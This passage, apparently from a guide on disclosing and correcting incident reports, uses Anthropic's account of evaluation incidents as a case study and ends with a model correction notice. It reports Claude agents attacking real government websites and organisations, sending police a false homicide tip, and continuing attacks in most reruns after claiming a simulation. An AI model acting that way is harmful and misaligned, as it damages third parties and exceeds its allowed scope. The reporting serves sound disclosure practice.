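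Further disclosures followed in October. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company withheld the agencies' names at their request, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. One event got outside confirmation, because the Philadelphia police had received a false tip from Claude about an unsolved homicide. These cases don't necessarily contradict September's claim, which allowed for less severe incidents, but they show why readers should notice such qualifications.

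California's law would probably not have required a report of the four incidents, because Anthropic described no deaths or injuries and found no attempt to evade oversight. A deadline that starts at discovery would also not have led Anthropic to find the incidents sooner. The fourth happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August.

### Correcting an error

Anthropic published its first account quickly and later had to withdraw part of it. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started its review on 23 July, identified three incidents the next day, told its partner and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and published on 30 July. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", largely because the models had repeatedly called their surroundings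 a simulation.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It also revised its July account, which had stressed that the company's newest model stopped after realising that its target was real. When Anthropic reran parts of that session, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

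Publishing within a week was still reasonable, since other companies could check their own tests for the same mistake. It would have been better to publish the events in July and leave the explanation open. Someone who reports a coding tool's failure with one transcript and an apology from the agent is in a similar position.

Anthropic handled smaller errors well. A day after publishing the September assessment, it added a dated note correcting how long an outside service had taken to respond and how many systems a model had entered. The note gave both the wrong and the corrected details, so anyone who had repeated an error could find it.

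A finder should do the same and state whether the advice to users changes. Suppose the finder in the Tool T case discovers that a script miscounted one run:

> **Correction, 20 December 2026:** This account first reported 15 failures in 20 runs of version 4.2. My script wrongly counted one run in which it had deleted its own temporary file. The correct figure is 14 in 20 (exact 95% interval 46–88%). The interval now includes a failure rate of 50%. I still recommend updating to 4.3.

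The same script counted the other runs, so the finder should recheck those before publishing a correction. A note at the end of the account can correct a small error. If the main conclusion was wrong, the note belongs at the top, and the headline has to change too. Deleting the page would leave people who had already read it with no way to learn of the mistake.

The finder should then send the correction to the vendor, the databases and any journalists who covered the story. Organisations that publish CVE records should update them when important information changes, such as when a fix becomes available, but may not know unless someone tells them.
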